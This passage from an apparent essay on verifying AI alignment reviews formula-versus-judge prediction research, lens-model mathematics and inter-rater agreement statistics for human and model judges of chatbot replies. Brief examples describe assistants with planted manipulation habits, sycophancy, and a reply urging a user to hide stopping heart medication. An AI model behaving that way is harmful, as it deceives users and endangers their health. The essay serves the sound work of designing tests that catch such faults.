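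Grove and Meehl counted a difference as notable if it was at least as large as the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time. By this standard, formulas did better in 64 studies, judges did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 64. In the full analysis, which Grove and four colleagues published in 2000, the counts were 63, 8 and 65, and formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The eight studies that favored judges had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attributed those results to chance and to judges having more information than the formulas.

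They also argue that ties should count for the formula, since it usually costs less. This is less persuasive for verification, where the harm from a false pass could far outweigh the savings on a judge's time. But even without the ties, someone choosing between the methods in advance would have had good reason to choose the formula.

The 2000 analysis also found that judges did worse relative to formulas when their evidence included an interview. A conversation with an AI model, like the "vibe checks" at OpenAI, has much in common with an interview, so the finding is a reason to doubt the overall impression testers take from it. Such conversations may still be useful, because testers can write down what they noticed and put it into a formula.

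Comparisons in hiring and admissions may be the most relevant for someone deciding whether to accept an agent. In 2013, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled 17 studies in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and what happened later.

| Outcome | Formula | Holistic judgment |
|---|---|---|
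| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Success in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organizations, and many had information that the formula did not use. The formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes under the strictest correction for formulas fitting old data better than new data, though the experts did not predict either one better. In one sample of 38 students, faculty ratings predicted academic success much better than the formula did, with a correlation of 0.74 compared with 0.54.

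Grove and Meehl found that judges' training and years of practice made little or no difference to how well they did compared with a formula.

### Noticing evidence and weighing it

Dawes offers a simple explanation in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), which is that people are good at choosing what to look at and describing what they see, but bad at combining those observations. His clearest example is Hillel Einhorn's study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Expert doctors looked at slides of each patient's tissue, recorded several characteristics, and rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients later died, so Einhorn knew how long each had lived. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with survival time, but a formula that combined the characteristics the doctors had recorded did predict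 it.

Pollock quotes a similar case from Meehl's book, in which skilled readers of case files rated several factors from a first interview. A crude formula made from their ratings predicted people's later progress, with a correlation of 0.52 in a new sample of 47 cases. The readers' own overall predictions were no better than chance, and the readers did not agree with each other.

Meehl compared this to a supermarket checkout. Nobody glances at the groceries and guesses that they come to about $17, because everyone accepts that people are poor at adding in their heads. The comparison is a little unfair to judges of AI systems, since each item in a supermarket has a price. A formula for judging replies would need a weight for a useful question and another for a manipulative compliment, and the woman with the two replies knows of no such weights.

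### The lens model

Psychologists have a way of separating the reasons that a judge falls short, based on the work of Egon Brunswik in the 1950s. In his lens model, a judge cannot see the outcome directly and has to look at it through a set of cues. A manager who wants to know how well an applicant will do the job might see a test score, a work sample and a reference. Someone can then find two weighted sums of these cues, one that best predicts the outcome and one that best reproduces the manager's verdicts. The lens model equation connects them:

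r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, define the terms, all of which are correlations:

- r_a is achievement, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the outcome.
- R_e is the correlation between the outcome and the weighted sum that best predicts it. It measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues.
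- R_s is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It measures how consistently the judge uses the cues.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge's weights are close to the right ones.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave over, meaning the part of the verdicts that the judge's sum misses and the part of the outcome that the best sum misses.

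The equation has only two terms because the leftover from a best-fitting weighted sum is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the same cues. The judge's verdicts can therefore track the outcome only if the two weighted sums agree, which gives the first term, or the two leftovers agree, which gives the second. A manager who correctly senses that one applicant's odd reference matters more than usual would have a positive C.

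Suppose G is 0.7, R_e and R_s are both 0.8, and C is zero. The judge's achievement is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.448. The weighted sum that best reproduces her verdicts does better than she does. It uses the same weights every time, so R_s no longer reduces the result, and the correlation with the outcome rises to G × R_e = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A formula fitted directly to the outcome would reach 0.8, because its weights would be right as well as consistent.

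The judge could make up the difference with insight that the weighted sum leaves out. Here √(1 − 0.8²) is 0.6, so the second term is 0.36 × C, and she would need a C of about 0.31 to match her own model. Kuncel and colleagues report that C is typically zero or very small. When judges depart from their usual weights for a particular applicant, they tend to make the prediction worse.

### A model built from verdicts

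The judge doesn't have to state any weights for this model, because someone else infers them from her verdicts. To build one for the woman, a tester would note features of each of the forty replies, such as whether it asks a useful question, says anything false or puts pressure on a decision. The woman would score each reply from 1 to 10 by feel. Regression, a standard statistical method, would find the weights that best reproduce her scores.

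The idea is older than the lens model. Dawes mentions that Henry Wallace, later vice president of the United States, proposed in 1923 to analyze "what is on the corn judge's mind" in this way. A weighted sum can predict which ears a corn judge will prefer even if it doesn't describe how he thinks.

In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built a model of each of 29 clinicians who had judged from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The models predicted the actual diagnosis better than the clinicians they imitated. Dawes says this was true of 26 of the 29, while Grove and Meehl say it was true of all 29.

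Kaufmann and Wittmann pooled 35 studies of such models, covering 52 tasks and 1,110 models. They measured the gain from replacing a judge with her model, which is G × R_e − r_a. The average gain was 0.07, enough to raise a correlation from 0.40 to 0.47, and it was positive in 42 of the 52 tasks. They also corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error and similar problems and estimated a gain of 0.23, which is not directly comparable with 0.07 because it comes from only some of the studies.

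Models outperformed novices by 0.12 and experts by 0.03. Kaufmann and Wittmann did not consider this clear evidence that expertise matters, and most of the novices and experts had done different tasks. The judges outperformed their models in some tasks. Clinicians who estimated people's IQs from an inkblot test beat their models by 0.14 and 0.17, and five students on the same kind of task beat theirs by 0.19.

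The result closest to verification is also the weakest. Where the outcome was objective, such as bankruptcy or rainfall, the gain was 0.08. Where it was subjective, the gain was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.25, so the true effect could be a substantial gain or a substantial loss. This estimate comes from only four tasks:

| Verdict | What it was checked against | Gain |
|---|---|---|
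| Severity of heart failure | One physician's opinion | 0.08 |
| Whether to prescribe an antidepressant | An expert on the guidelines | −0.05 |
| Whom to admit to graduate school | Later ratings by the faculty | 0.06 |
| Which of two bags a set of chips came from | A hypothetical judge | 0.15 |

In all four studies, the standard came from someone other than the judge. None tested whether a model can represent a person's own values better than her verdicts do.

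Whether a model beats the judge can also depend on the choice of cues and scales. Dawes describes a study in which 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and the models of their judgments about 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their models. Goldberg reanalyzed the data and rescaled the financial ratios, many of which had a few extreme values. After the rescaling, 72% of the models beat their officers. If a tester finds that a judge does better than the model of that judge, the tester may have chosen poor cues or scales to describe the replies.

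### Equal and random weights

Dawes showed that a formula can do well even if nobody has worked out the weights. He predicted how University of Oregon faculty would later rate 111 graduate students, using three numbers from their applications: an exam score, their undergraduate grades and how selective their college had been. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the later ratings, though this comparison covered only 23 of the students. A formula with weights fitted to part of the data and tested on the rest reached 0.38. When Dawes put the three numbers on a common scale and gave them equal weight, the correlation was 0.48.

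Fitted weights can do worse than equal ones because they also fit the chance patterns in a small sample. Dawes says that a tester needs 15 or 20 cases per feature before fitted weights work better. Forty replies described by four features give only ten cases per feature, so the woman's tester might do better with equal weights than with weights fitted to her scores.

Equal weights also lose little accuracy when the cues tend to go together. Suppose the right formula gives one cue twice the weight of another, and the two cues have a correlation of 0.5. The equally weighted sum has a correlation of 0.98 with the right one. If the right formula has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome, the equally weighted sum has a correlation of about 0.79. The sign of each weight matters far more than its size. If someone counts the second cue against a reply when it should count in favor, their sum has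 a correlation of only 0.19 with the right one.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, compared experts' hiring judgments with weights chosen at random but applied consistently to everyone, using three sets of data on 847 people. The random weights reliably did better than the experts. Yu and Kuncel take this as a reason to control inconsistency, either with a formula or by combining the judgments of several experts.

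Dawes also tested an equally weighted formula on marital happiness, which only the couples themselves could judge. He and a colleague subtracted how often couples argued from how often they made love. Of 30 couples who said they were happily married, only two argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. In a second group, 27 people rated their happiness on a seven-point scale. The difference correlated with their ratings at 0.40, and neither number was a significant predictor alone. This is some evidence that a crude formula can track a person's own evaluation of their life.

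These results should reassure someone who, like W. D. Ross, can say which considerations count for and against an act but not how much each one counts. CoVal provides similar evidence, since its core version counted every item equally and predicted people's rankings about as well as the weighted version.

But equal weights work well largely because good things usually come together in the cases people have studied. Applicants with high test scores tend to have good grades, so almost any reasonable formula picks the same people. An alignment test has to include cases in which considerations conflict, and there the weights matter more. In the example with weights of two and one, the match between the equal formula and the right one falls as the features come into conflict:

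| Correlation between the two features | Match between equal and right weights |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.95 |
| −0.5 | 0.87 |
| −0.8 | 0.71 |

In most conversations, an assistant might be kind by being honest, but in a few it might have to choose between the two. A formula that gives kindness and honesty the wrong weights could score the ordinary conversations almost perfectly and still be wrong about many of the difficult ones.

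The success of random weights also makes it harder to interpret models of judges. Grove and Meehl note that Goldberg's result is less interesting if random weights do as well as a clinician's own, and they did not know whether his models would have beaten a formula with equal weights. If the models would not have beaten it, they succeeded because they were consistent, and the clinicians' own weights contributed little. This would not matter to a hospital that only wants correct diagnoses, but it matters for alignment verification because the test is supposed to capture the judge's own weights.

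### Rare facts and good feedback

Meehl himself raised a famous objection to formulas. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night, and someone then learns that he is in a hip cast with a broken leg. Nobody should trust the formula now. It leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but there are many rare facts, and together they could affect a lot of cases.

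Grove and Meehl reply that judges think they see broken legs too often. If judges were usually right when they overruled the formula, they would be more accurate than the formula overall, and the studies show that they are not. The original example is also unusually clear, because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows what it prevents. A parole board that senses something special about a prisoner can't observe it as plainly or be as sure of its effect.

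Grove and Meehl admitted that this reply is incomplete, because judges also disagree with formulas through inconsistency. Suppose a judge and a formula disagree about 20 cases, each with a yes-or-no answer. In five of them the judge has noticed something like a broken leg, and she is right about four. In the other 15 she has applied her weights unevenly, and she is right about five. She is therefore right about nine of the 20 cases, and the formula is right about 11. But a tester who used the formula and let her overrule it only in the first five cases would get 14 right. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this, and suggested that judges should overrule a formula only when the evidence is very clear.

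An older result shows why the threshold should be high. In a study that Pollock quotes from Meehl's book, 14 counselors predicted the grades of 543 students. Counselors who knew the formula's prediction before making their own tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the difference was borderline significant. Seeing the formula's prediction still helped the weaker counselors, who then predicted as well as the good ones.

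Mellers, Lu and McCoy suggest in *Predicting the future with humans and AI* that people may resist a combination of human judgment and a formula less than a formula alone. For AI agents, the combination also has a safety advantage if the judge can overrule the formula only to reject an agent, never to accept one. Suppose 39 of an assistant's replies are excellent, but the fortieth tells a user to stop taking heart medication and hide this from the doctor. That reply would hardly change the average score over all forty. The judge would catch it, and she could not talk herself into passing an agent that the formula had rejected. This arrangement would also produce more false alarms.

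Mechanical combination can also treat a single fact as decisive instead of averaging it with the rest. For example, a rule can reject any agent that gives dangerous medical advice even once. The judge is still needed to notice decisive facts that nobody thought to include in the rule.

The other serious objection is that many judges in these studies never learned how their predictions turned out. Kaufmann and Wittmann excluded studies in which judges received feedback because, they said, judges rarely get it in real life. Weather forecasters do get it, and in four forecasting tasks, models of the forecasters predicted no better than the forecasters themselves. But that study had only four forecasters, two of them students.

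Feedback has not usually made human judges more accurate than a formula. In an experiment by Goldberg, judges learned immediately after each of 861 trials whether they were right, and they still did not come close to the accuracy of a formula that gave four test scores equal weight. Grove and Meehl conclude that feedback, when it helps at all, mostly brings weaker judges up to the level of better ones. They add that the same feedback can improve the formula.

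### When there is no outcome to check

All of this evidence comes from tasks where predictions could be checked against an outcome, such as how many months a patient lived, whether a firm went bankrupt, or what grades a student received. Even the subjective outcomes were rated by someone other than the judge. When a judge compares an agent with her own unstated values, there may be no such independent outcome, in which case nobody can show that a formula beats her the way Meehl's successors did.

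Dawes considered a version of this problem. An admissions committee might really want to predict what he called "professional self-actualization", which nobody can define precisely and would take at least 20 years to appear. He argued that the committee should still use a formula. It could choose cues that probably correlate positively with self-actualization and weight them equally, or it could model an expert's judgments. His extrapolation is reasonable, but every demonstration that such formulas work comes from a case where somebody could check the predictions against the outcome.

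In the lens model, a tester can calculate R_s from the judge's verdicts and the features of the replies, but every other term requires the outcome. Without the outcome, the tester can find out how closely the judge follows a fixed set of weights, but not whether those weights are right or whether her departures from them reflect insight.

A model of the judge removes only her inconsistency. If C is zero, dividing her achievement by R_s gives her model's achievement, whatever G is. With an R_s of 0.8, a judge whose achievement is 0.448 has a model that achieves 0.56, but if her achievement is zero, so is her model's. If her weights point the wrong way, so that G is −0.3, her achievement is −0.19 and her model's is worse, at −0.24.

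The Hodgkin's study is a real example. A formula fitted to survival times made good use of what the doctors had recorded. But models fitted to the doctors' overall ratings show a gain of −0.01 in Kaufmann and Wittmann's table, because they reproduced ratings that had almost nothing to do with survival. Nobody would have known which formula to trust without the survival times.

Similarly, if the woman overrates confident prose, a model of her scores will overrate it every time. The model's advantage is that the weight is visible. If a tester shows her that confidence adds two points to a reply's score, she may say that it should not, and the tester can set that weight to zero. But if the tester never lists confidence as a feature, the model may assign the weight to something that often accompanies it, such as length, and the mistake will be much harder to see.

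The model may also remove part of her values along with her mistakes. If its only relevant feature is "contains praise", it will average out her different verdicts on harmless and manipulative praise as if the difference were inconsistency. In hiring, the evidence that C is small justifies ignoring what the model misses, but nobody has that evidence for a person's values.

A tester can partly check this by having her score the same replies again some weeks later. If what she wants is whatever she reliably prefers, then the correlation between her two sets of scores shows how much of her scoring is stable. Call this correlation r. If her lapses are random, a single score from her has a correlation of √r with her stable preferences, and her model has one of R_s / √r. The model is therefore better than a single verdict only if R_s is greater than r. With an R_s of 0.8, the results are:

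| Correlation between her first and second scores | Her single verdict | Her model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

In the first row, everything the model misses is noise, so the tester should use the model. In the last row, she is more consistent than the model can explain, so the features leave out something she cares about. The tester should keep her verdicts and look for the missing feature. The calculation assumes that she has forgotten her first scores and that the tester has enough replies to estimate the weights well. It also counts a consistent bias toward confident prose as one of her values.

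The same check applies to Brown and colleagues' test, which uses the judge's own choices as the answer key. Research on models of judges suggests computing the answers from weights inferred from those choices instead, which would correct some careless choices. The check would show whether the features are good enough for this to be an improvement.

For some faults, testers can create an outcome by planting the fault themselves, and a formula then has the same advantages as in hiring. Suppose they find that a good assistant gives a troubling reply 5% of the time, while one with a planted habit of manipulation does so 20% of the time. If the replies are independent, a rule that rejects any assistant with five or more troubling replies out of forty would wrongly reject about 5% of the good ones and wrongly accept about 8% of the manipulative ones. The woman's assistant, with four, would pass.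 If 8% is too many, the testers can lower the limit to four, and her assistant would fail. The rule would then wrongly accept only about 3% of the manipulative assistants, but it would wrongly reject about 14% of the good ones.

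## How far judges agree and what agreement shows

The limit of five troubling replies depends on someone's opinion of which replies are troubling. Suppose the woman asks a colleague to read the same forty replies without seeing her verdicts. The colleague also rejects four, but only one of them is a reply that the woman rejected.

| | Colleague passes | Colleague rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
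| Woman passes | 33 | 3 | 36 |
| Woman rejects | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 36 | 4 | 40 |

Neither judge found five troubling replies, so each would accept the assistant. If a tester counted every reply that troubled either judge, the total would be seven and the assistant would fail.

### Agreement beyond chance

The two judges agree on 34 of the 40 replies, or 85%. That is only three percentage points more than chance would produce if each judge passes 90% of replies. Judges who chose their rejections at random would both pass a reply 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82%.

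The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced a correction for this in 1960, and Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, review the many extensions that followed. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Here it is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Chance alone would give 32.8 agreements out of 40, which leaves room for 7.2 more, and the judges managed 1.2 of those.

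A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance. Researchers often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, but these labels can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other.

### When bad replies are rare

If the two judges had each passed half the replies and still agreed on 85%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.70. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows the same effect with real data. Two examiners rated 60 eyes "yes" or "no" and agreed on 53. Kappa was only 0.18, because 52 of those agreements were "yes". When the researchers rearranged the data so that about half the agreements were "yes" and half "no", kappa rose to 0.77.

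Critics consider this unfair to the judges. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that two judges may both pass most cases because they correctly see that most are fine, but this agreement doesn't raise their kappa.

This matters for alignment because most replies from a misaligned agent may be harmless. Suppose two judges, whose mistakes are independent, each catch 80% of bad replies and wrongly reject 10% of good ones. These rates are the same in every row of this table.

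| Share of replies that are bad | Agreement | Kappa | Rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 0.49 | 89% |
| 10% | 81% | 0.31 | 47% |
| 2% | 82% | 0.10 | 14% |

These judges can recognize a bad reply, despite a kappa of only 0.10. The low kappa does reflect real disagreement about which replies to reject. When only 2% of replies are bad, most rejections are mistakes, so one judge's rejection is a poor guide to what the other will reject.

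Kappa is also unstable when judges reject few replies. If the woman and her colleague had shared two of their four rejections instead of one, kappa would have been 0.44. If they had shared none, it would have been −0.11, although they would still have agreed on 80% of the replies.

If both judges pass everything, kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. This happened in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), where raters scored 11 AI benchmarks on eight dimensions and gave all 11 a zero on the same dimension. An agent that behaves well throughout a test could produce the same result, and the test would not show whether the judges could have recognized a fault.

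A tester who wants to know how well judges agree about faults should therefore give them replies in which faults are common, and report how often they reject the same ones. A random sample of ordinary conversations would contain too few faults. To build EUDAIMONIA, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, researchers filtered 1.4 million English requests and kept 1,047 that had drawn a possible violation from ChatGPT. The filters covered only casual conversation and probably missed some violations, but a random sample of 1,000 requests might have contained only one or two such cases.

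### Measuring agreement on scores

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges who sort replies into categories, and Fleiss' kappa handles more judges. Ordinary kappa is less suitable for scores, because it treats a 3 and a 4 as no closer than a 1 and a 5.

Krippendorff's alpha takes the distance between scores into account. It also works with any number of judges and with missing ratings, which is useful when each judge reads only some of the replies. It is

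α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average disagreement between scores of the same reply and D_e is the disagreement expected if the scores were shuffled among replies. If judges disagree about each reply as much as shuffled scores would, alpha is zero.

An intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical scores when every judge has scored every reply. It is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies:

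ICC = V_replies / (V_replies + V_judges + V_rest).

V_judges is variation in how strict the judges are overall, and V_rest is the remaining variation, including judges' reactions to particular replies. If the three parts are 4, 2 and 4, the ICC is 4 / 10 = 0.40. Some versions of the ICC leave out V_judges, so a judge who always gives one point less than another still counts as agreeing. This can mislead in verification, because the stricter judge will fail more agents if both use the same passing score.

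An ICC falls when replies vary little in quality, just as kappa falls when faults are rare. If all the replies deserve about a 4, even small differences between judges will outweigh the differences between replies.

### What more judges can fix

A score's reliability limits its validity. A score contains a stable part and random error. Because random error does not correlate with the criterion, the correlation between the score and the criterion can be at most the square root of the score's reliability. With a reliability of 0.40, that maximum is about 0.63.

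Averaging the scores of several judges raises the limit. If r is the reliability of one judge, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k similar judges as

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

For five judges with a reliability of 0.40 each, this is 2 / 2.6, or 0.77, and the highest possible validity rises to 0.88.

The formula assumes that judges' scores share only what they are supposed to measure. Suppose instead that 30% of the variation in each judge's scores comes from the quality of the advice, 10% from a liking for confident prose that all the judges share, and 60% from independent error, and that confident prose is equally common in good and bad advice. The judges' scores still correlate at 0.40, but a quarter of that correlation comes from the shared bias.

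| Judges averaged | Reliability | Highest possible validity | Validity in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Averaging across judges removes their independent errors but not the bias they share. This bias doesn't show in the reliability column, which would look the same without it.

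Judges can also share a mistake that comes from their instructions. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked three model judges whether replies followed OpenAI's Model Spec. In one case, a user's friend lay unconscious beside a pool and nobody there knew CPR. Three assistants explained how to do it, and all three judges marked all three replies as violations because the rule called for a disclaimer and only generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues thought the judges had followed the narrow wording of a badly written rule and missed its purpose. A fourth judge that read the rule the same way would have made the agreement look stronger.

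### How well people agree about AI behavior

People can agree well when they are told in advance which fault to look for. To check the labels in *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed annotators a request, a reply and one requirement, such as not claiming to have a body or not offering unsolicited praise, and asked only whether the reply broke that requirement. Six annotators worked in pairs on 90 replies and agreed on 88.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.76.

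In a second study, annotators judged 180 replies, 20 for each of nine requirements, and agreed on 86.7% of them (kappa 0.73). Kappa was lowest, at 0.47, for speech designed to sound human and highest, at 0.90, for three requirements, including the one on made-up personal details. For flattery, the annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time, while three model judges agreed with them only 65% to 70% of the time. The woman who objected to the compliment may therefore be relying on a perception that other people share, even though it is hard to automate.

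These conditions favored agreement. The annotators were members of the researchers' group, who may have learned to read the requirements in the same way. Violations were also common among the replies, which avoided the low kappa values that rare violations can produce. The annotators did not have to work out what was wrong, which was the hard part for the ChatGPT testers who felt that the model was slightly off.

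Agreement is weaker when people have to say how serious a fault is. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, had five people assess 73 replies from Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, with about three assessments per reply and 236 in total. The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.58 for whether a reply was sycophantic and 0.21 for how sycophantic it was on a scale from 1 to 5.

Part of this drop may come from the statistic, since ordinary kappa counts a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement. The replies were also harder than usual, because Keough favored ones on which a model judge had been inconsistent. The panel consisted of Keough, three family members and one other person, so it was far from independent. The average of 0.58 also leaves out one pair of raters, for whom kappa was undefined because one of them had given all 18 shared replies the same label. Counting that pair as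 zero lowers the average to 0.52.

An earlier version of the paper reported a kappa of 0.71, which Keough withdrew after failing to reproduce it. The figure seems to have come from 18 replies and three raters, after a fourth rater who agreed with nobody was excluded. Excluding a dissenter usually raises agreement, but it doesn't make the remaining raters more accurate, and the dissenter may have been right.

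Ahmed and colleagues paid three online annotators to judge whether 60 replies complied with statements from the Model Spec, and found little agreement beyond chance. The three pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. The researchers attribute this to most of the replies being compliant, which is reasonable but probably not the whole explanation. In their main study, a model judge rated about a fifth of GPT-4.1's replies as noncompliant. If a fifth of the 60 replies were bad, the two hypothetical judges who catch 80% of bad replies would reach a kappa of about 0.43. The annotators may have been less skilled than that or read the statements differently. With only 60 replies, a few different verdicts could also have changed the kappas considerably.

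The judges in the fourth study had much more relevant training. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and drinking. After a 90-minute session discussing the scales and practicing together, the psychiatrists scored the replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The ICC was 0.30 for active listening, the highest of the eight, and 0.09 for boundaries, which covers how clearly a reply explains the chatbot's limits and when it recommends professional help.

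| Study | Judges | Replies | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, first study | 6, in pairs | 90 | Does it break this requirement? | Kappa 0.76 |
| Huang and colleagues, second study | 6, in pairs | 180 | Does it break this requirement? | Kappa 0.73 |
| Keough | 5 | 73 | Is it sycophantic? | Kappa 0.58 |
| Keough | 5 | 73 | How sycophantic is it? | Kappa 0.21 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 3 | 60 | Does it follow this statement? | Kappa −0.02 to 0.23 |
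| Jafari and colleagues | 3 | 360 | How good is it on eight scales? | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |

Psychiatrist A tended to give higher scores than psychiatrist C. Across all the scales, A's score was higher in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. On the boundaries scale, C scored 332 of the 360 replies as 2, including 163 of the 170 that A scored as 4.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20. A steady difference in strictness between the psychiatrists is enough to make alpha negative, even if they did not rank the replies in opposite orders. If one judge gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, the gap between their scores on each reply would be larger than the average gap after shuffling all the scores, because shuffling sometimes pairs a 4 with a 4.

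In interviews, C said a reply earned a high score only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. C worried that a chatbot knows little about a user's situation, including how isolated the person is. A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came from different clinical philosophies rather than measurement error.

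The interviews are good evidence that the difference over boundaries was deliberate. The broader claim that each psychiatrist applied a coherent philosophy has weaker support. The paper treats C's high scores on two harm scales as a sign that C saw the most danger, but the printed scales give a 5 to replies with no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists followed the printed scales, C was the strictest about quality and the least worried about harm.

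The psychiatrists also disagreed more on some of the most dangerous subjects. On average, a score differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts and by 0.46 points for replies about attention deficit disorder. The difference is modest, but it means the judges were least consistent in an area where wrongly passing a reply could lead to a death.

### Noise, unclear instructions and different values

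Judges can disagree because of noise, meaning lapses that vary between occasions, such as misreading a sentence. They can also disagree because their instructions are unclear or because they want different things from the agent. Adding judges will reduce the effect of noise, and better wording can fix unclear instructions, but neither will remove a difference in values.

Some problems with instructions are easy to spot. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), four annotators sorted 48 AI answers into three classes. Their agreement (average kappa) was 0.63 on the complete answers but 0.14 on ten that a length limit had cut off. Ten answers is a very small sample, but people would plausibly disagree about an unfinished answer unless their instructions specify whether to judge what is there or guess the rest.

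Judges can also disagree about what a rule means. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three model judges check 5,000 replies against the Model Spec. One flagged 48% of them as problematic, and the other two each flagged about 36%. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42. The paper attributes most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the rules rather than oversights. For one reply about finance, one judge accepted educational examples as enough, while another objected that there was no explicit disclaimer.

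Repeated ratings by the same judge show how much of the disagreement is noise. A tester asks two judges to score the same replies again some weeks later, then compares how well each judge's scores correlate with their own earlier scores and with the other judge's. If the judges' lapses are independent, the correlation between their stable opinions is roughly

(correlation between the judges) / √(first judge's correlation with herself × second judge's correlation with herself).

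Suppose two judges correlate with each other at 0.40.

| Each judge's correlation with their own earlier scores | Correlation between their stable opinions | Main cause of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.89 | Noise |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | A lasting difference |

In the first row, each judge's repeated scores barely agree, so different judges' scores could hardly agree either. In the second row, each judge has a steady opinion, but the opinions differ. The tester should also compare the judges' average scores, because a constant difference in strictness doesn't affect correlations. The tester should not show the judges their earlier scores, since the choice blindness studies suggest that some would go along with them.

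A lasting difference may come from the instructions, because a judge can misread a rule the same way every time. To find out, the tester can ask the judges how they read the rule, rewrite it so that only one reading is possible, and have them score the replies again. If they now agree, at least about what the rule says, the instructions caused the disagreement. If they understand the rule the same way but still disagree about whether an assistant *should* follow it, they may have different values, or they may want the same outcome but expect different consequences. One psychiatrist said that judging a reply meant imagining who would receive it, and that another psychiatrist might imagine someone else.

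Disagreement on the boundaries scale seems to reflect both an unclear instruction and a difference in values. A score of 2 was for replies that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role. A reply with no disclaimer that did not overstep fitted neither description, so A and C had to decide which part mattered more, and they apparently chose differently. Two separate questions would have been clearer. The psychiatrists would probably agree on whether a reply includes a statement that it comes from an AI, and they could then disagree openly about whether that statement is necessary.

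Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so nobody can say how much of the remaining disagreement was noise. Keough did collect repeated ratings, but from four model judges, which each scored 1,200 replies three times. Differences between replies accounted for 67% of the variation in scores. Of the rest, a little under half came from the same model giving the same reply different scores, and a little over half came from differences between models. The common practice of asking one model three times and taking the majority verdict therefore addresses only the first of these two sources, which is about half of the remaining variation.

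### Averages that match nobody

The average of several judges' scores is probably closer to the truth than most of the individual scores when the judges disagree because of noise, but when they disagree about values, it may describe a standard that none of them holds. For example, where psychiatrist A scored a reply's boundaries 4 and psychiatrist C scored them 2, the average is 3. On the scale, a 3 means that the reply has a partial disclaimer and is slightly too directive, which neither psychiatrist said.

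An average also hides how much judges disagree. A reply that two judges both score 3 has the same average as one they score 5 and 1, but both judges find the first reply mediocre, while one finds the second excellent and the other finds it unacceptable. A tester who has only the average cannot tell which kind of reply an agent is producing.

Averaging more judges' ratings raises the ICC without making the judges agree more. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the overall ICC from 0.27 to 0.53, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. Ten similar psychiatrists would reach 0.79, which most researchers would consider good. The higher figure would mean only that another ten psychiatrists with a similar mix of opinions would produce nearly the same average.

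Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping each expert's scores separate, labeled with the approach behind them, and having a person review the replies on which experts disagree. They also argue, fairly, that averaging is a policy choice because it settles whose standard an agent will meet. But that policy is sometimes reasonable. If A would score a firm referral 5 and a long supportive conversation 1, C would do the reverse, and both would give a 4 to a reply that combined them, averaging would favor a compromise that both can accept. The compromise would be legitimate because the judges were willing to accept it, not because averaging had canceled out their errors.

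### Agreement with one person and with a group

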